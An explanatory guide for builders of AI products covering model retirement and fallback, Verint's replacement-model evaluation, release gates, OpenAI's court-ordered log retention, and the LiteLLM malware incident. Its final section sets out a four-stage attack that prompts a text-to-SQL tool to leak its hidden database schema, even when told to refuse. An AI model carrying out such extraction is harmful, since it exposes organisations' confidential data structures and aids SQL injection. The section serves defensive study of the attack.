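Anthropic's built-in fallback switches models only when a safety classifier declines a request. It returns overload, rate-limit and server errors to the builder, who needs separate code or a gateway to switch models during an outage. The builder also needs a large enough usage allowance on the fallback model to handle the extra traffic. If a provider withdraws a popular model, many customers will probably turn to the same substitutes at once.

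The builder should include the fallback model in the daily tests, since it can also change or be retired. By running the hospital tool's 200 questions, the builder might find that the fallback counts patients correctly but often joins tables incorrectly. The tool could then use the fallback for counts and tell the nurse that it can't answer other questions for now.

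## Verint: choosing a replacement model for 5.3 million monthly interactions

A builder replacing a model may have a dozen candidates and thousands of test answers, far more than people can grade each time. Verint, which sells software for customer-service call centres, faced this problem when Claude 3 Haiku was nearing retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the company chose a replacement in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. They all work at Verint, so this is another insider's account.

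Verint's product answers questions for call-centre staff while they deal with customers. It handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, for dozens of companies. The software finds relevant passages in a company's documents, and the model must answer only from those passages, with citations. The model has to reply in XML, a text format with labelled parts, and one of those parts is a flag for "I don't know".

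Anthropic announced Claude 3 Haiku's retirement on 19 February 2026 and shut it down on 20 April. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, kept the model available for longer. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 10 September as the last day in most regions and dates in November for six others, and warns that prices may rise in the final months. A product that runs in several regions can therefore have several deadlines for replacing the same model.

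Verint wanted a replacement that was at least as accurate as the old model, as fast and about as cheap. It preferred "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but didn't want the model to say this too often when it could have answered. Answers also had to sound as if they came from a human expert, without phrases such as "according to my sources".

### Checking the automatic grader against people

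Eleven models passed Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. The team tested them on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD, two public question-answering benchmarks, and on an internal set about customer-service documents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. Since an automatic grader makes mistakes, the team measured how often and allowed for them:

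1. Three people graded 146 answers, picked at random from all the models' output, without seeing the automatic grades.
2. The team counted how often the automatic grader passed the answers that people had judged right, and how often it passed the wrong ones.
3. The grader marked each model's answers to the full test sets.
4. A Bayesian calculation combined the two sets of grades. It treats the grader's true error rates as unknown and gives more weight to values that fit the human grades better.
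5. A computer repeated the calculation many times with different plausible error rates. The middle 90% of the results gave an interval for the difference in accuracy between each candidate and the old model.

The team compared five automatic grading methods. The best one, which gave the grader the source passages as well as a reference answer, passed 37 of 40 right answers on the internal set and 5 of 14 wrong ones. A "faithfulness" score from Ragas, a widely used evaluation toolkit, passed 36 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, so a pass was weak evidence that an answer was right. The team dropped SQuAD because people had found too few wrong answers in it to measure how often the grader passed them.

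The human grades were not perfect either. One of the three assessors misread a passage about benefits and marked a wrong answer as right. The assessors also disagreed at first about incomplete answers, then agreed that if a question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is wrong. But the grader's instructions allow an answer that gives one of several options. This mismatch may explain some of the wrong answers the grader passed, and a builder could fix it by giving the assessors and the grader the same rules.

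### A worked example

Suppose the hospital tool's new model answers 1,000 test questions and the automatic grader passes 900 of them. Staff check 100 answers from several models and find 80 right and 20 wrong. The grader passed 78 of the right answers (97.5%) and 10 of the wrong ones (50%), so its pass rate on these answers was 88%, which is 8 percentage points too high.

Subtracting 8 points from 90% gives 82%, but this isn't quite right, because the grader can only be generous about wrong answers, and the new model may give fewer of them. If *x* is the share of the new model's answers that are really right, then

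0.975*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.90

which gives *x* = 0.40/0.475, or about 84%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a formula for its uncertainty. Here the 90% interval runs from about 77% to 94%. Most of that width comes from the small human sample, so grading another 10,000 answers automatically would hardly narrow it. In one of the paper's examples, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-checked answers.

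If staff had graded 100 answers only from the new model, without an automatic grader, the interval would have been about 12 points wide. The grader is worth the effort mainly when a builder can reuse one human sample to compare many models.

Unlike this calculation, Verint's assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading. In the example, an answer that passes would then have a 66% chance of being right (0.975/1.475), one that fails would have about a 5% chance, and the new model's estimated accuracy would be only 60%. Equal odds are a poor starting point, because people had judged 74% of the sampled answers right on the internal set and 88% on HotpotQA.

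The grader passed 81.9% of the answers from one candidate, Qwen3-32B, on the internal set. Casey and colleagues estimate the model's true accuracy at 60.8%, while the standard correction with the same average error rates gives about 84%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, because a higher pass rate always gives a higher estimate when every model has the same error rates. Verint's figures are therefore better evidence of which models improved on the old one than of how much they improved.

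### Which models passed

The first two columns of figures show the estimated change in accuracy relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90% intervals. The next column shows how often each model answered "I don't know" on the internal set and on HotpotQA.

| Model | Internal set | HotpotQA | "I don't know" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 11.7%, 5.5% | Old model |
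| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | 3.2%, 3.5% | Main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | 2.1%, 4.0% | Chosen for reading files |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | 4.3%, 8.0% | Finalist, high price |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | 5.3%, 4.0% | Finalist, high price |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | 1.1%, 4.5% | Finalist, missing in three regions |
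| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | 3.2%, 7.5% | Too slow |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | 5.3%, 2.5% | Not clearly better |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | 4.3%, 10.5% | Not clearly better |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | 11.7%, 4.0% | Worse |

The other two candidates, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, failed before this stage because they could not reliably produce the XML format. Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.

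Verint's written procedure is to reject a model that is measurably less accurate than the old one. In practice the team was stricter and also rejected Gemma 3 27B and Nova Lite, which might have been slightly better or slightly worse than the old model. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have eliminated some models unnecessarily because their test sets were small.

Verint based some of these decisions on very small counts. The paper says the internal set has 51 questions, but a rate such as 1.06% fits one answer in 94. If there were 94 answers, Verint dropped Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, because 7 answers had bad formatting, compared with 2 without it. That difference could easily be chance, though the reasoning mode wasn't more accurate either.

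Verint did not choose the most accurate candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, because it was expensive and available in only one of the four regions outside the US that the paper lists. Qwen3-32B was cheaper than the old model, answered in about 0.6 seconds instead of more than one, and was available in all four. But it can't read files. Nova 2 Lite can, but it was available in only one of the four regions. Casey and colleagues say that the two models together give full regional coverage, but they don't explain what happens to files in the other three regions.

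Verint's old prompt worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as five rewritten versions, three of them produced by automatic tools. One tool's version was 3.3 points less accurate on HotpotQA. Another gained 8 points on the internal set, but the model answered "I don't know" more than three times as often, and there was no gain on HotpotQA. Tursio needed new prompts to recover its scores, perhaps because its old prompts left more unstated. Rewriting a prompt without testing it is risky whether or not the old one still works. When Commey added generic rules to a prompt for a small open-weight model, the number of answers that passed checks on citations and content fell from 26 of 30 to 9.

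### One set of error rates for every model

Verint's method assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when the rates differ. Two models answered the same biology questions, and the first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, the first appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points less. One grader had passed the first model's right answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for the second model.

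Verint's grader was much better at telling right from wrong, with gaps of 53 points on the internal set and 78 on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues also argue that access to reference answers makes the grader less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. That is reasonable, but they can't check it with only about 55 human grades on the internal set, or about five for each of a dozen models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4 might also favour answers from other Claude models, which would have helped the candidates that Verint turned down.

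Fiedler's remedy is to measure the grader separately on each model's answers. Doing this for every candidate would multiply the human work, but a builder could do it for the final two or three.

### Written requirements and gates that block an update

Verint's procedure chooses a model from a list, while Chishti and colleagues propose a way to decide whether an update is fit for release. The builder writes testable requirements for the product and groups the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. An automatic check in the release process, called a gate, then compares each group's results with that group's threshold. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it, even if the overall score has gone up.

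For the hospital tool, the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Tests | Gate opens if |
|---|---|---|
| The database can run the query | 200 ordinary questions | At least 98% run |
| Patient counts are right | 200 questions with checked answers | The new model makes no more errors than the old one |
| Users see only records they are allowed to see | 300 attempts to get others | None succeeds |
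| The tool admits when the database has no answer | 100 unanswerable questions | It does so at least 95% of the time |

As with Tursio's testbed, a perfect score on a small test set proves little. Chishti and colleagues suggest allowing no security violations, but a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 78% chance of passing all 25 tests in a set of that size, and about a 5% chance of passing all 300 in a larger one.

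The paper's own experiment was small. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for coding tasks in three groups (authentication, data validation and structured output), ran each three to five times on seven Claude models, and collected the 525 to 875 answers by hand. Code for databases and authentication stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that nobody had asked for. The paper gives examples instead of pass rates and reports no case in which a gate blocked an update. It supports grouping tests by risk, but gives little evidence on whether the thresholds would work.

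*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that a gate in actual use approved 36 of 38 test runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. Both rejections came in the first two runs, so the gate was tested on few bad releases afterwards. No approved version later failed the gate, which shows that the gate was consistent but not that users had no problems.

A gate also tests only the requirements that someone has written down. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, looked at a replacement model recommended by Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models. Moving from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of 50 "approve" or "decline" decisions, and approvals fell from 46% to 12%. The two models ran with different settings, which may account for part of the change. A gate that checked only for a valid "approve" or "decline"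 would have let this update through, so a lender would also want a limit on how far the approval rate can move.

### Releasing a new model gradually

Test questions never cover everything users ask, so many builders try a new model on live traffic before switching fully. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes three ways to do this. In a shadow deployment, both models answer real requests, but users see only the old model's answers while the software records the new model's. A canary release gives a small share of users the new model's answers. An A/B test compares the two models' effects on a business measure, such as how many customers' problems get solved.

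For high-risk clinical uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with a shadow deployment, so that nobody acts on the new model's answers until staff have assessed them. This roughly doubles the cost of each request. It also sends real patients' data to the new model's provider, so the contract has to be in place first.

Commey suggests a canary release to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with a return to the old model if results get worse. How much this reveals depends on how much traffic the product has. At Verint's volume, 5% of traffic for two days is about 17,700 answers. If the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 5% to 6%, the team would see about 1,060 instead of 885, a far larger difference than chance would explain. A hospital tool with 5,000 questions a day would collect only 500 answers in the same trial and see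 about 30 instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need to run the trial for weeks.

Live trials can miss wrong answers that look plausible. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues for using both live trials and fixed test sets, because a change can do well on a fixed set and still fail on unusual documents.

A well-prepared team can do all this quickly. OpenAI reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, had test results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release, and moved from GPT-4 in days after A/B tests. OpenAI published this as a customer success story, so the migration probably went unusually well.

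AWS may cut off customers who have not used a deprecated model for 15 days, so a builder who keeps one in reserve should keep sending it some requests. Using the old model only for risky questions may not be worth the trouble. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, they found a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of three updates.

### What it costs, and what happens at the deadline

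Commey puts human grading at $1,000 or more per 1,000 answers and automatic grading at $10 to $50. At those rates, 146 answers graded by three people would cost Verint about $440, and roughly 5,000 automatic grades would cost at most $250. The paper doesn't report Verint's actual costs. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since people had to vet the models, build the test sets and agree on what counts as a right answer. A two-person company could afford the grading and a 25-prompt gate, but would struggle to vet eleven models for privacy and licensing.

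Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, Verint's grader, on 15 June 2026, and AWS followed in October. Verint can still use the human grades to measure a new grader's error rates on the same 146 answers, provided it saved those answers. Builders should also save the old model's answers to the full test sets before that model shuts down, because afterwards they can't generate more for comparison.

Verint tested only in English, although the product supports several languages, and relied on the models' multilingual training for the rest. Its style check looks for known bad phrases, so it would not catch a change in length, such as the typical HotpotQA answer falling from about 108 words with the old model to 49 with Nova 2 Lite. Average scores can also hide worse answers to some questions, perhaps all from one client company. Casey and colleagues report no results from after the release, so it is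 unknown whether customers noticed.

A gate can't keep a retired model running, so if no candidate has passed by the shutdown date, the builder must release one that failed, narrow what the product does or switch it off. Builders may also be getting less time to choose. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises six months' notice in most cases but only 45 days in others. A builder should therefore check how long each candidate is likely to remain available, which Verint's procedure doesn't mention. Verint's list included Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though Anthropic had retired that model from its own service in October 2025.

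Verint's main choice, Qwen3-32B, offers some protection because the company could run this open-weight model itself if the cloud companies stopped offering it.

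## Where prompts go after they are sent: a court order at OpenAI and breaches at suppliers

Builders who call a hosted model rely on a contract to limit how long the provider keeps their prompts, while a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep its prompts there. In 2025 a US court suspended OpenAI's limit for four and a half months. In March 2026 attackers hid malware in LiteLLM, a popular gateway for calling AI models, to steal passwords and keys from the builders who installed it.

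### What OpenAI deleted, and what it had to keep

OpenAI normally removes prompts and answers from its API logs after 30 days. When ChatGPT users delete a chat, it disappears from their accounts immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives both periods and an exception for data the company must keep by law.

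That exception began to matter after The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The newspaper wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced them, and in January 2025 it and other publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting its output logs, its records of conversations. Wang, the magistrate judge who settles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. On 13 May Wang ordered it to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

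In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, schools and governments. Wang declined to reconsider, reasoning that someone who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall might hear about the suit and delete the chats. The deleted chats might therefore differ from the billions that OpenAI still had. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it fair to infer that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

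That reasoning fits ChatGPT users, who choose which chats to delete. The order also covered ordinary API logs, which the reasoning fits poorly because OpenAI deletes them on a schedule, whatever they contain.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero data retention. Customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had no stored prompts to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were also exempt, though the court did not confirm this for Enterprise until 27 May, two weeks after the order. Paying for a business service therefore did not guarantee an exemption. A small clinic on the Team plan was covered, as was any builder with a standard API account.

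OpenAI stored the preserved data separately, where only a small legal and security team could open it, and the publishers did not receive it automatically. The main effect on builders was that OpenAI held far more of their data for far longer. Suppose the hospital tool was sending 5,000 prompts a day. OpenAI would normally hold 30 days' worth, or 150,000 prompts. By 26 September, when the order ended, it would also hold the 680,000 prompts that had fallen due for deletion in the 136 days since 13 May.

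The two sides agreed on the end date in October, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could go back to deleting new data, but it had to keep the data it had already set apart, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement sets no date for deleting the data it kept. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the publishers named, mostly news sites, wherever the requests come from. Customers on that list can't return to 30-day deletion with everyone else.

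### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. According to OpenAI's page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million from consumer ChatGPT, with identifying details removed.

OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample and that Stein affirmed the order in January 2026, rejecting the argument that it would invade users' privacy. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times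 Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The 20 million conversations contained no API traffic from builders. But if an employee had pasted a customer's record into a personal ChatGPT account, that conversation could have been in the sample, and only OpenAI's redaction would have protected the customer.

According to the publishers' joint filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. OpenAI had added extra layers to an AI redaction tool, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

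In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it went on deleting chats after the order and destroyed nearly all its API logs. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices. The claim about API logs is reassuring for builders, since it suggests that OpenAI had been deleting their data on schedule. But the publishers also allege that, soon after the suit began, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the newspaper's complaint. If so, OpenAI can search those logs for as long as they exist.

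A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete, even if the affected customers have nothing to do with the case. OpenAI published its explanation of the order on 5 June, 23 days after Wang signed it. A builder who had promised its own customers deletion within 30 days could have been breaking that promise for three weeks before reading about the order. Such a promise needs an exception for legal orders, or a provider that never stores the prompts. Choosing a different provider doesn't remove the risk. According to OpenAI, Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit.

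### What OpenAI's terms promise now

OpenAI's *Your data*, which sets out the API terms, states that the company has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in. By default, OpenAI stores logs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, and these logs can include prompts and answers. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is needed to protect its services or other people from harm. Some parts of the API also store content for the builder to reuse.

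| Part of the API | Stored by default | Stored with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Nothing, with the exceptions below |
| Responses | Monitoring logs, up to 30 days, and the response for at least 30 days | Nothing, with the exceptions below |
| Audio transcription | Nothing | Nothing |
| Files, batches and fine-tuning jobs | Monitoring logs, up to 30 days, and the content until the builder deletes it | Possibly the content, until the builder deletes it |
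| Conversations | Everything, until the builder deletes it | Possibly the content, until the builder deletes it |

Two builders with the same contract can therefore leave very different amounts of data at OpenAI, depending on which features they use. With Responses, the `store` setting in the request can turn off storage of the answer. OpenAI keeps conversations and files in the retired Assistants API indefinitely unless the builder deletes them, so a builder who moved to a newer service without deleting the old data may still have patients' questions stored there.

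OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero data retention, and the arrangement has several exceptions. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any flagged image for a person to review, because US law requires it to report such material. If the model calls an outside service through the API, that service applies its own retention rules. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a particular model and customer after notifying the customer in writing, and in some of these cases it may keep flagged content and let its staff read it. The customer's own administrators can switch the protection off for a single project, so a builder should check each project as well as the account-wide setting.

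OpenAI offers data storage in ten regions but runs models in only three of them: the US, Europe and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates. A hospital in Canada could therefore keep its stored data in the country while OpenAI processed its prompts elsewhere. Customers also need approval for special retention terms to use any region outside the US.

The regional promise also does not cover what OpenAI calls system data, such as billing records. System data includes the structured output schema, a template that the builder supplies to fix the format of an answer. If the hospital tool's template has a field called `hiv_status`, OpenAI could store that name outside the chosen region even though it keeps the patients' records inside. Neutral field names would avoid this.

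### When a new model brings new data terms

Retention terms can also change when a builder changes model. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its policies for such models apply wherever the models are sold, including through other companies' clouds. A customer with a negotiated contract could keep its old terms only by staying on older models.

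Anthropic gave security as its reason for requiring data logs. Some attacks are spread over many requests, each harmless on its own, and a system that doesn't retain requests can't connect them. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but thought it essential.

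OpenAI agreed that some threats appear only across several requests. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a different solution called Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps the prompts on its own servers and automated systems check them for patterns of misuse. OpenAI learns only what type of risk the systems found and how serious it is.

Anthropic followed on 1 September with a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that customers can store the data in their own cloud account, hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. Eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system is available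 to them. A hospital that needs zero retention may now be able to use Fable 5 as a fallback, which was impossible under the June rule.

Both arrangements store prompts with the customer instead of the provider. That keeps the prompts out of a lawsuit against the provider, but a court could still order the customer to hand over its copy, and the customer has to protect that copy from theft.

So a builder migrating to a new model needs to check the data terms as well as the answers. Regression tests run before a switch in June would not have revealed that Anthropic was now keeping every prompt for a month.

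### Malware in a gateway

LiteLLM is open-source, and developers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware that stole credentials and files.

The attack began with another supplier's tool, Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers ran before each release to scan for security flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which exposed a token, a kind of password for software, according to GitLab's security advisory *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, according to researchers cited in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*, so a builder who read that code before updating would have seen nothing wrong.

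Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from the first upload, at 10:39 UTC. *When security scanners become the weapon*, from the security firm Integrity360, reports that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after that upload. The longer estimate is more likely, because a block after 40 minutes would have come before anyone reported the malware to PyPI. In Integrity360's timeline, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after a fault in it crashed their system, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) states that the firm was the first to report it. Builders checking whether they were affected should use the longer period.

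The attackers also used the maintainers' accounts to close the public discussion of the problem, and bots flooded it with hundreds of messages. By 16:00 UTC PyPI had deleted both versions.

*LiteLLM* (janetteguzman, 2026), a post by the community manager on HP's data science forum, lists the malware's targets as secrets for cloud accounts, remote server logins, Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines) and cryptocurrency. FutureSearch found that the malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters. GitLab advised anyone who had installed and run an affected version to assume that every credential LiteLLM could access was exposed, and to replace them all.

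LiteLLM's developers found no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions, and an outside security firm reviewed that work. They paused releases, rebuilt their release process with more isolation between its steps, and published a clean version on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). People running the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected because the image installs fixed versions of its packages and so did not pick up the new ones, according to LiteLLM's notice as reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

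### Why a gateway raises the stakes

Any malicious package can steal what the program that includes it can reach. The theft is worse in a gateway, which holds a key for every provider it switches between and handles every prompt. Each fallback provider the builder adds exposes another key.

A thief with a stolen provider key can run up charges and may also be able to read stored data. Any software that presents a key with the right permissions can usually retrieve the files and conversations a builder has left with the provider. Deleting old uploads reduces the amount of data a thief could reach.

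For the hospital tool, the database password is more dangerous than any of these keys because it opens the records themselves. If the tool uses LiteLLM as a library inside its own program, LiteLLM can reach everything the program can, probably including that password. If LiteLLM runs on a separate machine with only the provider keys, malware there could still read prompts as they pass through, but would have a harder time reaching the database.

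A gateway does help protect data by giving the builder one place to strip identifiers from prompts, limit which products may use which providers, and replace a key quickly. A two-person company with one product and one provider gains little from this and might be safer calling the provider directly, with a short piece of its own code to change the model name.

### Reducing what there is to lose

Sending less data reduces exposure the most, because data that never leaves the hospital can't end up in a provider's logs or be stolen from a gateway. If one question in ten needs patient records, a tool that attaches records only to those questions would leave about 15,000 prompts with patient data in a 30-day log, compared with 150,000 if it attached them to every prompt. To summarize patient 2041's treatment, the software can fetch the treatment and diagnosis columns and leave out the name and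 address. The prompt would still expose the schema, the wording of the question and the records the task needs.

The builder can then remove identifiers from what remains. The software replaces "patient 2041" with "patient A" before sending the question, then puts the real number into the query that comes back. MaskSQL also hides table and column names, which takes more work.

Removing identifiers is easy when the software knows which field holds them, but unreliable in free text. If a detector finds 95% of identifiers and misses are independent, about 40% of doctor's notes with ten identifiers will still contain at least one after redaction (1 − 0.95^10). A stricter detector misses fewer but also removes words the model needs, which is what went wrong with OpenAI's 19 billion redactions. A note without names can still identify someone if it combines a rare disease with an admission date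 at a small hospital.

Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a court or a thief can obtain at once. The builder can apply for zero data retention, turn off optional storage, and set uploaded files to expire. It also has to check its own systems, since gateways, error trackers and the product itself may all record prompts. A hospital gains very little from zero data retention if its own error log keeps two years of full prompts.

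Shorter logs make unannounced changes harder to investigate. The builder can still run its daily tests, using questions about invented patients, and log the model name, the stop reason and whether each query ran. But if a wrong answer came to light months later, the builder could not check exactly what the user had asked. Even with no logs, the provider still processes each prompt to answer it.

Giving each product its own key, and using different keys for test and live systems, limits the damage from a theft but doesn't keep data from the provider. The builder can cancel one key without stopping everything, and can see in the provider's usage records which key a thief is using. But a gateway that serves every product holds all of those keys in one place, which undoes much of this separation unless the builder runs several gateways or gives each one only the keys it needs. A stolen key works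 until somebody notices the theft and revokes it.

Checking packages before updating protects against a narrower danger, but it would have been enough here. A builder can fix the exact version of every package and record its checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. LiteLLM published checksums for the releases it had audited. A checksum shows only that the file is the one the builder recorded, so a builder who recorded the checksum of a malicious release would keep approving it. Waiting before installing new releases reduces that risk. PyPI removed the bad LiteLLM versions within about five and a half hours, so anyone who waited a day would have avoided them.

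The delay leaves a builder exposed when a release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, so the builder needs a quick way to make exceptions. Waiting also doesn't protect against malware that goes unnoticed for weeks. FutureSearch found this malware quickly because the attackers made a mistake that crashed a computer.

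## Reconstructing a hidden database schema from a text-to-SQL system

A hospital can have a good contract with its provider and still leak the structure of its database to its own staff. Text-to-SQL tools often display the SQL they generate so that users can check it or learn from it, and every correct query contains real table and column names. *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (Klisura and Rios, preprint 2024, NAACL 2025) showed that someone who sees only this output can piece together much of the schema.

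### Why the schema has to be in the prompt

Leaving the schema out of the prompt prevents the model from revealing it, but can make the tool nearly useless. In the Oracle study by Mishra and colleagues, published in July 2026, GPT-4o-mini answered 62.6% of 500 business questions correctly when the prompt listed the tables and columns it needed, and 2.2% when it didn't.

The model doesn't necessarily need the whole schema, though. Choosing tables for each question did not reduce accuracy compared with giving the model a hand-written description of every table, which resulted in 62.0% accuracy. This is weak evidence for larger databases, because this one had only eight tables and there was little to leave out.

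### What a name gives away

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, explains that a schema shows what an organisation records and can leak through a query or an error message even when no rows come back. The survey treats such a leak as a disclosure in its own right. If a bank had a table called `merger_candidates`, an employee who saw the name would learn about a plan that management hadn't announced.

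Knowing the real table and column names also helps an intruder carry out SQL injection, an attack in which someone types text that a badly written program passes to the database as part of a command. The intruder can aim the command at a particular column instead of guessing. Keeping the names secret slows an intruder down, but it should never be a database's main protection.

### The attack in four stages

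Klisura and Rios assumed an attacker who can type questions into the tool and read its replies, but can't open the database and knows nothing about it. The attacker also uses a second model, GPT-4, to interpret the replies.

1. The attacker sends the tool a first batch of 50 inputs. Some are meaningless text and others ask about the database's structure, directly or indirectly. The tool's model often replies with SQL that uses names from its prompt.
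2. The second model reads the replies, lists the tables, columns and data types it finds, and guesses which related tables probably exist.
3. The second model writes 30 more questions aimed at the gaps, and the attacker puts them to the tool.
4. The second model combines all the replies into a single reconstructed schema.

The researchers ran these stages once for each database, but an attacker could repeat them. Even ordinary use reveals much of a schema. The nurse's query about last month's HIV-positive admissions contains the names of two of the hospital's three tables, the column that links them, and the admission date and HIV columns.

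### Scoring a reconstruction

Klisura and Rios measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the schema's real names that the attacker found).

Suppose a clinic's database has five tables: patients, admissions, prescriptions, staff and invoices. The attacker's reconstruction has six. It includes the first four, misses invoices, and adds appointments and wards, which don't exist. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The F1 score is

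2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

A score of 1 means the attacker found every table and invented none. The researchers scored each database separately and averaged the scores.

A guessed column counts as correct only if the attacker also names the right table. An attacker who places `hiv_status` in the admissions table instead of the patients table is scored as having one wrong guess and one missed column, despite having learned that the database stores HIV status. The column scores therefore understate what an attacker learns. The F1 score also gives every name the same weight, so it doesn't show whether the attacker found the one table that mattered.

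### How much the attack recovered

The researchers ran the attack on two public collections of databases. Spider has 200 databases, with an average of 5.1 tables each. BIRD has 95, with an average of 7.4, and they are closer to the large, untidy databases that companies use. The table gives F1 scores for the full attack. "Told to refuse" means the tool's prompt included an instruction to protect the schema.

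| Model inside the tool | Spider, tables | Spider, columns | BIRD, tables | BIRD, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, told to refuse | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
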